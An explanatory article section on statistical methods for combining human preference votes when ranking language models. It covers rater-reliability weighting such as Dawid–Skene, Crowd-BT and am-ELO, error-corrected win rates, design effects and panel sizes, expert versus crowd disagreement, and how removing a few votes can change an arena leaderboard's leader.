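The Dawid–Skene method is often used to pick the most probable answer for each item. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should keep the probability instead. A response that is 80% likely to be correct earns 0.8 of a point, and a model's score is the average over all its responses. The paper calls this posterior expected credit. In the ten comparisons, X earns 0.99 for each of the first four, 0.97 for each of comparisons 5 and 6, 0.63 for comparison 7, 0.37 for comparison 8, and almost nothing for the last two. Its average is 69.5%, close to its majority win rate of 70%.

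The aim is a ranking that doesn't depend much on which raters took part. To measure a method's stability, Bonagiri and colleagues rank the models using all the raters, then again using a random subset, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Stability is the average tau over all subsets of a given size and, like reliability, it doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct.

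For real votes, their appendix instead reports how much a system's rank varied across random subsets of raters. The table shows the average standard deviation of the ranks, so lower figures mean steadier ranks.

| Dataset | Raters | Systems | Pairwise agreement | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Posterior credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot responses) | 65 | 6 | 53.0% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
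| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 8 | 2 | 84.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 169 | 2 | 77.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (summaries of medical evidence) | 2 | 6 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

On MT-Bench, where raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, model ranks varied about a quarter less with posterior credit than with majority voting. With all the raters included, every method ranked the six models in the same order, but the scores differed. Vicuna-13B's score rose from 0.478 under majority voting to 0.622.

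The low agreement on MT-Bench is partly a result of how Bonagiri and colleagues prepared the data. Their method needs a label for each response, but each vote compares two responses, so they counted a win as correct, a tie as partly correct and a loss as incorrect. A response that beats a weak opponent and loses to a strong one therefore gets conflicting labels, even if all the raters agree about both pairs. This may be why the 53% agreement is lower than the 63% that Zheng and colleagues reported for MT-Bench votes, ties included. Bonagiri and colleagues tried several ways of scoring ties, and only the top two models ever swapped places, but changing how ties are scored doesn't remove the conflicts caused by different opponents.

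The perfect results on ConvAbuse and QAGS are weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because each dataset has only two systems and so only two possible orders. MSLR has 78 labels from two raters. Any smaller group is a single rater, whose reliability can't be estimated from agreement, so it isn't surprising that posterior credit did slightly worse there.

The researchers also ran simulations with known right answers. When 40% of the raters were adversarial, the mean squared error of the models' scores was 0.0084 with majority voting, 0.0055 with posterior credit and 0.0035 with Dawid–Skene. Even then, all three methods ranked the models with at least 98.8% accuracy. With only three labels per item, a common panel size in crowd evaluation, posterior credit had a slightly larger error than majority voting (0.0057 against 0.0048). It was also no more stable than Dawid–Skene at any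 of the four panel sizes tested, so the improvement in stability seems to come mostly from weighting the raters rather than from partial credit.

### Rater ability in ranking models

An evaluator with many models can estimate the raters' reliability and the models' scores together. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this by extending the Bradley–Terry model, and called the result Crowd-BT. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that X beats Y, and η is the probability that a rater reports the true preference, then

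probability that the rater votes for X = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

In Crowd-BT, if response A is better than response B with probability p, a rater with reliability η votes for A with probability ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). With p = 0.7 and η = 0.8, this probability is 0.62. For a rater with η = 0.5, it is 0.5 whatever the value of p, so that rater's votes have no effect on the models' scores. If η is close to 0, the rater nearly always votes the wrong way, and Crowd-BT counts each vote as evidence for the other response.

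In simulations where raters were right 67% of the time on average, Crowd-BT put 86.9% of pairs in the correct order, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When raters were right only 33% of the time, it ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly, so the ranking was almost reversed. Starting from each rater's results on five pairs with known answers raised this to 89.7%. In a test where 624 real crowd workers judged which of two texts was harder to read, the gain was much smaller, from 68.2% to 69.8%.

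Weighting can also make a ranking worse. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, tested Crowd-BT against an unweighted model and their own method, BBQ. BBQ assumes that each rater either judges properly or answers at random, and it uses a prior on rater quality to keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of raters and counted how often each method's top model matched that of a reference ranking.

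| Votes | Unweighted | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (over 100,000 comparisons of language models) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

Crowd-BT did worse than no weighting in two of these three cases. Aczel and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly when raters make fewer than 40 comparisons each. They found that BBQ did no better than the unweighted model when there were few raters or few votes per rater. Screening mattered more than weighting here, because even the unweighted model did far better with screened raters than BBQ did with unscreened ones. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of ranking and paid for the image-compression study.

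Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, added rater ability to the Elo system, which the early Chatbot Arena used. In their model, the probability that rater k prefers model i to model j is

1 / (1 + exp(−θ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the models' scores and θ is the ability of rater k. A rater with a high θ usually picks the higher-scoring model even when the gap is small. A rater with θ = 0 votes at random, and one with a negative θ tends to vote against the ranking.

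The researchers used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, collected between April and June 2023. They kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. Accounting for each rater's estimated ability only slightly improved predictions of which model would win. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.749 to 0.758, with an uncertainty of about 0.007 on each figure.

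They then corrupted the votes of up to half the raters in four ways: turning every vote into a tie, reversing every win, replacing each win at random with a tie or a loss, or mixing these changes. Turning votes into ties hardly affected the ranking under any rating method. In the other three tests, am-ELO reduced the inconsistency between the rankings before and after corruption to about 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. It also identified the corrupted raters with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) of 90%, or up to 95% with a slightly higher cutoff.

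These simulated voters were easier to catch than many real ones would be. Even the "random" ones never voted for the model they had originally chosen, so they opposed the ranking and got negative abilities. A person who really clicks at random agrees with the ranking about half the time, so their ability would be near 0, and a cutoff at 0 would miss many such people.

am-ELO also has to assume that most raters are honest, because turning the ranking upside down and reversing the sign of every rater's ability fits the votes equally well. The researchers choose between the two by requiring the abilities to add up to 1. When they dropped this rule and ran the method from five random starting points, two of the rankings came out in one order and three in the reverse.

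Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the same kind of formula for AI judges and make a good case against ignoring differences in ability. In their simulations with judges of differing ability, the 95% intervals from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true scores less and less often as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. They caution that ability here means how strongly a judge's choices follow the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is objectively correct.

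### Correcting a win rate for known errors

An evaluator who already knows how often raters make errors can correct the win rate directly, without weighting anyone. Suppose X's response is better in a share w of comparisons, and every rater picks the wrong response with probability e. X gets a vote when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

observed = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

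Solving for w gives

w = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an observed vote share of 62% and an error rate e of 20%, w is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70%. The earlier correction for random votes is a special case. Random votes are wrong half the time, so if 20% of votes are random and the rest are right, e is 10%.

The error rate used to correct a win rate must be the error rate of the judgments that win rate is based on. In the earlier example of majority voting, three raters with independent error rates of 20% produce a wrong majority only 10.4% of the time, so correcting the majority's win rate with e = 20% would overstate X's lead.

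The correction becomes unstable as e approaches one half, because dividing by 1 − 2e, which approaches 0, magnifies any mistake. The table shows the corrected win rate for an observed rate of 62%, with the margin of error from 1,000 independent votes.

| Assumed error rate | Corrected win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | ±3 points |
| 10% | 65% | ±4 points |
| 20% | 70% | ±5 points |
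| 30% | 80% | ±8 points |
| 35% | 90% | ±10 points |
| 38% | 100% | ±13 points |

These margins assume that the evaluator knows e exactly. If e could be anywhere from 30% to 35%, the corrected win rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, before accounting for sampling error. An error rate above 38% would imply an impossible win rate of more than 100%. At 50%, the votes split evenly whichever model is better, so no correction can recover the true win rate. Evaluators usually estimate e from comparisons with obvious answers. Raters make more errors on harder comparisons, so the correction tends to be too small.

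Raters may also make errors more often in one direction. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, studied AI judges and used two accuracies, q₀ for comparisons in which people prefer the first model and q₁ for the rest:

w = (observed + q₁ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

One of their judges, Gemini 1.0 Pro, had an average accuracy of 78.2% on the better model's wins and 52.6% on its losses. If that model really wins 70% of comparisons, this judge would give it a win rate of 69.0%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The judge's overall error rate would be 29.5%, and the formula with a single error rate would wrongly adjust 69.0% to 96%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap in accuracy arises because the better model's wins are easier to spot than its losses. Human raters may well have the same problem.

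Bayesian versions of the correction account for uncertainty in the accuracies. Gao and colleagues tested two. The first draws 10,000 sets of plausible values for the observed win rate and the two accuracies, applies the formula to each, and summarises the results. The second is a Bayesian form of Dawid–Skene. With accuracies learned from human votes on other pairs of models, the second version reduced the average error in the win rate from 6.5 to 3.4 percentage points on one dataset and from 16.7 to 11.5 on another, but increased it from 7.9 to 8.4 on a third. Both versions improved as people judged more of the comparisons being evaluated, and judging 30% was generally enough to beat the uncorrected win rate.

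### Too few votes and shared errors

Estimating a separate error rate for each rater takes many votes. If a rater's true error rate is 20%, an estimate from 16 votes has a margin of error of about 20 points, even when the evaluator knows the right answers. Workers in the study by Gienapp and colleagues each cast about 16 votes on which response was better overall. With 100 votes, the margin would still be about eight points. Most visitors to an open arena cast far fewer, which is why the am-ELO study had to leave out 87% of the conversations. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a way to combine AI judges' scores, cites earlier findings that models that estimate rater error rates need many votes per item and perform about equally well when raters are similarly reliable.

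Shared errors are a more serious problem because extra votes don't help. Suppose again that two members of a three-person panel submit the same chatbot's choices, while the third reads the responses. The first two always agree, and the third agrees with them 70% of the time. Dawid–Skene with one error rate per rater will estimate that the first two never make mistakes and that the third is wrong 30% of the time. These estimates would be the same whether the chatbot was excellent or terrible, because the method assumes that raters make errors independently and so attributes their frequent agreement to accuracy. *AGORA* points to newer models that estimate which AI judges depend on each other, but an evaluator would need enough overlapping votes to fit them.

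### When a minority has different tastes

Reliability weighting also assumes that each comparison has one right answer, which is often false when raters have different tastes. Suppose 70% of raters like detailed answers, 30% like short ones, and everyone votes consistently. In half the comparisons between models X and Y, X's response is detailed and Y's is short, so X gets 70% of the votes. In the other half, all raters agree, and each model wins equally often. X's overall vote share is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%.

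Dawid–Skene will normally treat the majority's choice as correct in every comparison. The people who like short answers then appear to be wrong half the time, as if they had voted at random. If the method uses one error rate per rater, it gives their votes no weight, and X's win rate rises to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. Crowd-BT and am-ELO have a similar weakness, since they also estimate raters' reliability from how well their votes fit everyone else's. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method could obscure genuine minority views.

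Passonneau and Carpenter rightly point out that a biased rater may often be wrong and seldom agree with others, yet still provide a lot of information if the model estimates a separate error rate for each answer. In the example, people who like short answers never choose X when the method labels Y as better, so a vote for X from one of them is conclusive. But the method uses that vote only as evidence of what the majority prefers, and X's win rate is still 75%. Their point is therefore a good defense of these methods for questions of fact, where an overly strict rater's votes can help to establish the truth, but not for preferences.

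A second defence is that the methods allow for difficult comparisons. According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which applies a Dawid–Skene-style model to human preferences, raters who get many ambiguous comparisons are not unfairly penalised, because the model estimates their reliability together with the true preferences. This is doubtful for the basic method. If the estimated probabilities for a comparison are 50:50, any vote on it counts as half right and half wrong, which pulls the rater's estimated accuracy towards 50%. Some later models estimate the difficulty of each comparison separately, which should help, but they still assume one right answer.

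The best argument for weighting is that equal weights give someone who clicks at random as much influence as someone who reads both responses. As with rules for removing raters, the evaluator can avoid penalising unusual tastes by basing the weights on something other than agreement with other raters, such as accuracy on questions with known answers or how consistently people repeat their own votes. In the example, people who like short answers would do as well as everyone else on both tests.

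## How far win rates and rankings depend on who votes

The usual margin of error for a win rate is calculated as if every vote were independent, but votes on the same comparison are not, because the raters saw the same two responses. If X's answer to one prompt is plainly better, the second and third raters will probably choose it too, and their votes add little information about how X does on other prompts.

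### How agreement enters the margin of error

For a vote-share win rate w, from N comparisons with K votes each, the variance is about

variance = w(1 − w)/(NK) × [1 + (K − 1)α]

The part before the bracket is the variance if all NK votes were independent. The bracket adjusts for the correlation between each vote and the K − 1 others on the same comparison. α is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with each vote recorded as the model it favors, and is roughly the correlation between two raters' votes on one comparison. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

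Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Kish proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as neighbourhoods, and its square root is the factor by which clustering widens a confidence interval. In a panel evaluation, each comparison is a cluster of votes.

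Suppose that w is 0.6, α is 0.21 and the evaluator can collect 300 votes. With one vote on each of 300 comparisons, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. With three votes on each of 100 comparisons, the design effect is 1.42 and the standard error is 3.4 points. The table gives the standard error for other ways of dividing the 300 votes among comparisons.

| Design | α = 0 | α = 0.21 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
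|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 comparisons, 1 vote each | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 comparisons, 3 votes each | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 60 comparisons, 5 votes each | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 30 comparisons, 10 votes each | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 8.9 |

When raters agree more, extra votes on a comparison add less information because they mostly repeat the first. At α = 0.21, one comparison can provide only as much information as 1/0.21, or about five, independent votes, however many raters vote on it. Using more raters per comparison increases panel reliability but makes the win rate less precise if the total number of votes is fixed.

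An evaluator who puts alpha by position into the formula will overstate the error. If the sides are random, the two versions are related by

alpha by position ≈ (2w − 1)² + 4w(1 − w) × alpha by model

In the earlier example where every comparison splits 60 to 40 for X, alpha by position is 0.04. Alpha by model is 0 because the votes are independent, so one rater's vote for X doesn't make another rater more likely to vote for X.

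For the ten comparisons of X and Y, w is 0.667 and α is 0.275, which gives a standard error of about 11 points. Treating the 30 votes as independent would give 8.6 points. X's vote share in the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so these votes don't establish that the pool prefers X.

Taking a majority vote increases the lead but doesn't solve this problem, because it also increases the standard error. If raters split 60 to 40 for X on each of 100 comparisons, X's expected win rate by majority vote of three raters is 64.8%, with a standard error of 4.8 points, so its lead over 50% is 3.1 standard errors. X's share of the individual votes has a smaller expected lead, 10 points, but a standard error of only 2.8 points, so that lead is 3.5 standard errors.

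### Choosing between more comparisons and more raters

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for the number of independent votes an evaluator needs:

votes needed ≈ 2.63/δ²

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 0.5. This many votes will detect the difference 90% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A win rate of 60% takes 263 votes and one of 55% takes about 1,050. For the two-point rating gap between seventh and tenth place in Arena's November ranking, an expected win rate of about 50.3%, the rule gives roughly 300,000 votes on that pair alone. The Bradley–Terry model lowers that number by also using votes against other opponents, but it remains very large.

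When a panel judges each comparison, the evaluator has to multiply the number of single votes required by the design effect. At α = 0.21, detecting a 60% win rate takes about 373 votes from panels of three, compared with 263 single votes. Using panels takes fewer comparisons, about 125.

That saving matters when comparisons are expensive, for instance if specialists write the prompts. If preparing a comparison costs c times as much as one vote, the panel size that gives the smallest error for the money is about

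K = √(c(1 − α)/α)

At α = 0.21 and c = 4, the best panel has four raters. If preparing a comparison costs almost nothing, for example when a developer samples prompts from old chats and both models answer in seconds, one vote per comparison is best. An evaluator who also wants to measure agreement can assign panels to a subset of the comparisons and collect one vote on each of the rest.

Experimental evidence from translation supports the same conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of up to 15 systems. They then simulated many smaller evaluations by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings, and measured how often a repeat would preserve every significant difference between systems. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend using one rater per item and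 as many items as possible. They warn that the balance between rater variation and item variation may differ in other tasks.

Their data also illustrate how poorly agreement on single items predicts agreement on an overall ranking. On a single document, two raters' rankings of the systems had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.29 for English–Chinese, compared with 0.40 for English–German. When Riley and colleagues ranked the systems over all the documents that two raters shared, tau was higher for English–Chinese (0.85) than for English–German (0.69).

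### When a few raters cast most of the votes

The variance formula assumes that a rater's votes on different comparisons are unrelated. If one rater always likes long answers and X writes long answers, that rater will favour X on prompt after prompt. When each rater casts m votes, the variance becomes

variance = w(1 − w)/(NK) × [1 + (K − 1)α + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater on different comparisons.

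Suppose ρ is 0.02, so raters' personal win rates for X have a standard deviation of about seven points. If 60 raters each judge five of the 100 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 points, hardly more than before. If three raters each judge all 100, it rises to 5.2 points. A confidence interval from resampling the comparisons leaves out the error from differences between raters.

Unequal workloads have a similar effect. If one of ten raters casts half the votes and the other nine split the rest equally, the error due to raters is as large as if 3.6 people had shared the work equally. By default, many platforms, including Mechanical Turk, let fast workers do as much as they like. Riley and colleagues recommend giving every rater an equal share, though this slows the work down because the fastest raters reach their limit early.

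*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the people who supply preference data often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. It adds that nobody has directly measured how strongly their votes are correlated as a result.

Even a tiny correlation between votes could matter. Lee calculates the effect of a correlation that every vote shares with every other. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes 1,051 independent votes, and a correlation of 0.0001 raises this to 1,174. At 0.001, the formula gives no solution, so no number of votes is enough. A correlation of that size amounts to a shift in the whole pool's win rate with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which more votes from the same pool can't average out.

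Lee also looked for correlated votes in Arena data and found almost no effect on the margins of error. But Lee checked only for correlation between votes on the same prompt, not between votes by the same person, and Arena's prompts rarely repeat. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that its Arena data do not identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes, so nobody can calculate m or ρ from those data.

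### The case for more than ten raters

In *Forest vs Tree*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters when comparing two models. They found that the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten raters per item, which seems to contradict the advice to collect one vote per comparison.

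They used a simulator fitted to real human labels to generate three sets of answers: one from human raters, one from a model A that answers exactly as the raters do, and one from a model B whose answers have some added noise. A good evaluation should find that A is closer to the humans. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 answers and the number of answers per item from 1 to 500. For each design, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference if the two models were equally good.

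The labels came from social media comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES), texts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably separated the models at one noise level, with the best number of answers per item in brackets. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the raters'. Total variation is the distance between the distribution of a model's answers and the distribution of the raters' answers.

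| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Large panels of raters are best for measuring the spread of opinion on each item. Finding out that 30% of people consider a comment toxic, for example, requires asking many people about that comment. Measuring accuracy requires only the most common answer, and one rater per item was usually best for that. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) likewise recommends collecting more items to see whether a model matches the majority, and more raters to capture the range of opinions.

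A win rate is an average over comparisons, so it resembles accuracy more than total variation. Evaluators need large panels of raters to find the prompts on which people are divided over X and Y, but not to estimate how often people prefer X.

There are other reasons not to apply the figure of ten raters to pairwise votes. The simulations used classification data, in which people put one text into a category. Each simulated model also gave K answers per item, so a higher K meant more model output as well as more raters. Model B's flaw affected every item, so it could be found by studying very few of them. The last row of the table, with 240 answers per item out of a budget of 250, covers only one tweet. Real models do better on some prompts than others, so an evaluator should not rank two chatbots on one prompt.

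A companion paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why the choice of measure matters so much. It tests a measure called Wins, the share of items on which one model's answers are closer to the raters' than the other model's are. Raters do not choose between two responses. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins the item, and A still wins if a new set of raters changes its error to 0.11. Extra raters therefore seldom change which model wins an item, so adding items helps more than adding raters. Adding raters helps more when the measure is the average size of the error, because every small change in error affects the average.

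Both papers treat answers to different items as independent, as if no rater judged more than one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It resamples real labels from datasets that identify the raters, once tracking each rater across items and once ignoring who gave which answer.

Ignoring which rater gave each answer made the evidence look stronger than it was. In DICES, where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, the p-value for accuracy with a budget of 5,000 answers was 0.019 when raters weren't tracked and 0.045 when they were. When the difference between the models was smaller, accuracy needed 25,000 answers to reach significance without tracking, and 50,000 weren't enough with it. For the average error in the spread of answers, tracking raised the best number of raters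 from 40 to 100. In the toxicity data, where the same people judged batches of 20 comments, tracking raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 answers.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that people who build evaluation datasets should consider collecting more raters per item. In DICES, however, every rater judges every item, so more raters per item also means more raters in total. The variance formula separates the two. For the same 300 votes as before, with w = 0.6, α = 0.21 and ρ = 0.02, if the same raters judge every comparison, the standard error is 7.5 points with one rater, 5.2 with three, 4.9 with five and 5.3 with ten. If 300 different people each cast one vote, all on different comparisons, it is 2.8 points. The follow-up is a good argument for recruiting more people, but for a win rate it is usually most efficient to give each person fewer comparisons rather than put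 more people on each one.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

All these formulas describe what would happen with other raters from the same pool. *Whose Gold?* (August 2026) examines what happens when the pool changes. It uses MultiPref, in which two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models.

The crowd and expert pools had two raters each, so a pool often had no majority. The two experts, for example, gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons. The main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two raters in each pool agreed with each other. Even on these, the two pools gave different answers 23.6% of the time, counting ties as answers, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The paper calls 9.2% a floor because comparisons on which raters agree are probably easier. That is plausible,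 but the study can't confirm it because a divided pool has no winner to compare.

The pattern was similar on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged some of the same material. On 246 comparisons where the members of each group agreed with one another, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Yet on each dataset, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. When the pools reached opposite verdicts on individual comparisons, some of these differences favoured a given model and others went against it, so they mostly cancelled out. On MultiPref, replacing experts with crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

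A shift of that size is more likely to reorder a ranking when the models are close. Two neighbours swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping. On MultiPref, the gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping but kept its order.

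*Whose Gold?* then estimates the chance that a change of pool would displace at least one model on a longer leaderboard.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance of a changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

These estimates assume that the shifts are independent across models, roughly follow a normal distribution, and stay the same size as models are added. They also assume that the models' win rates are evenly spaced over the same range, however many models there are. Win rates on real leaderboards are often tightly clustered, which would make a swap more likely.

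The paper supports its 0.28 for six models by noting that resampling the actual comparisons also changed the order 28% of the time. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the resampling used the real, uneven gaps between models and the formula used even ones. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 0.61. It could hardly give 0.28, since one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Resampling comparisons also keeps the same experts and crowd workers, so it measures something different from the formula. The exact probabilities are therefore doubtful, but the general point is sound: six well-separated models can keep their order under a change that would reshuffle twenty close ones.

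It is also unclear how much of the 1.9 points is due to expertise. Replacing two crowd workers with two others would have changed the win rates somewhat too, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

The ranking was less stable when raters in the same pool disagreed and a rule had to decide the result. The paper tested four such rules on all 10,461 comparisons. Three left the ranking unchanged, including one under which the two pools picked opposite winners 29.8% of the time. The fourth counted response A as the winner if either rater chose it, response B only if both did, and a tie otherwise. Under this rule, experts and crowd workers ranked four of the six models differently, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings fell to 0.47. The paper attributes this to an imbalance in the data, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A. The mirror-image rule, which favors B, had no such effect. Evaluators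 are unlikely to choose the fourth rule, but its effect shows a risk of using panels of two, where a rule may decide half the comparisons.

The choice of pool also affects how good an AI judge looks. Three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons in both orders. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict both times, all three agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Across all comparisons, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval included zero. So the judges probably do agree more with the crowd, but only slightly. One judge agreed with the crowd 54% of the time and with the experts only 47% of the time, so a developer who reports a judge's agreement with humans should say which humans.

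The paper suggests that the judges may have learned crowd tastes from training data that crowd workers supplied, but could not test this. Other choices mattered more than the pool. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the required answer format changed, one judge gave the same verdict just 47.2% of the time.

### How few votes can change first place

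Open arenas have far more votes than any panel study, but their top models are much closer together. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another.

Because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, the researchers used calculus to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores exactly. The recalculation confirms any change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would have the same effect.

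Upsets have the most influence because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of a win. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win has a pull of 0.05 and a loss has a pull of 0.95. In the two votes in question, GPT-4, ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

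Removing two specific votes changed the leader mostly because the top two models were practically tied. An evaluator wouldn't normally lose exactly those two votes. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other arenas they tested, the leader never changed.

They also tested rankings that allow for margins of error, as Arena's do. In these, a model ranks first if no other model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change the leader, and how many to change the group in first place.

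| Votes from people | Total votes | To change the leader | To change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The top group counts as changed even if a model only joins it, which is why fewer removals were enough to change it in Search Arena in the last column. Huang and colleagues argue that ignoring statistical uncertainty therefore explains only part of the fragility.

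A lead can be trustworthy even if removing a small percentage of the votes would erase it. In a contest between two models with n votes, a lead that is only just statistically significant is about 2√n votes, and removing that many of the winner's votes erases it. This is 6% of 1,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million, so a big arena will look more fragile than a small one by this measure even when the evidence for both leads is equally strong. The researchers tentatively credit MT-Bench's robustness to its expert raters and careful prompts, but it may also come from having far fewer votes and only six models, with a clear leader.

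Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi checked the finding on the same Chatbot Arena votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (May 2026). To change the leader, they had to remove five votes or reverse three. The small difference from the two removals Huang and colleagues needed presumably comes from details such as the treatment of ties.

They then applied a stricter test, which required the lower model's whole confidence interval to end up above the higher model's. Across seven datasets, this took 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. The ranking as a whole barely moved. Even reversing 30 votes, chosen to disrupt it most, lowered Kendall's tau only to about 0.985, or around 15 swapped pairs of models out of 2,016. Random changes had almost no effect.

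Removing a whole model changed the rankings more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its contests, which made up 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the other models changed rank and one moved ten places. Many pairs of models on an arena have rarely been compared directly, so their relative positions depend on how each did against shared opponents. An arena that retires an old model and discards its votes can therefore reorder the remaining models, even though the votes between them haven't changed.

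Removing votes only tests how firmly the existing voters support a ranking. A different crowd might vote differently, which could affect Arena's ranking more than a handful of upsets. The first and tenth models in the November ranking were 26 rating points apart, a difference of at most 3.7 percentage points in win rate. If changing the pool of voters shifted Arena's win rates as much as it shifted MultiPref's, even those two models would have about an 8% chance of swapping places, and the models between them would be much more likely to swap.
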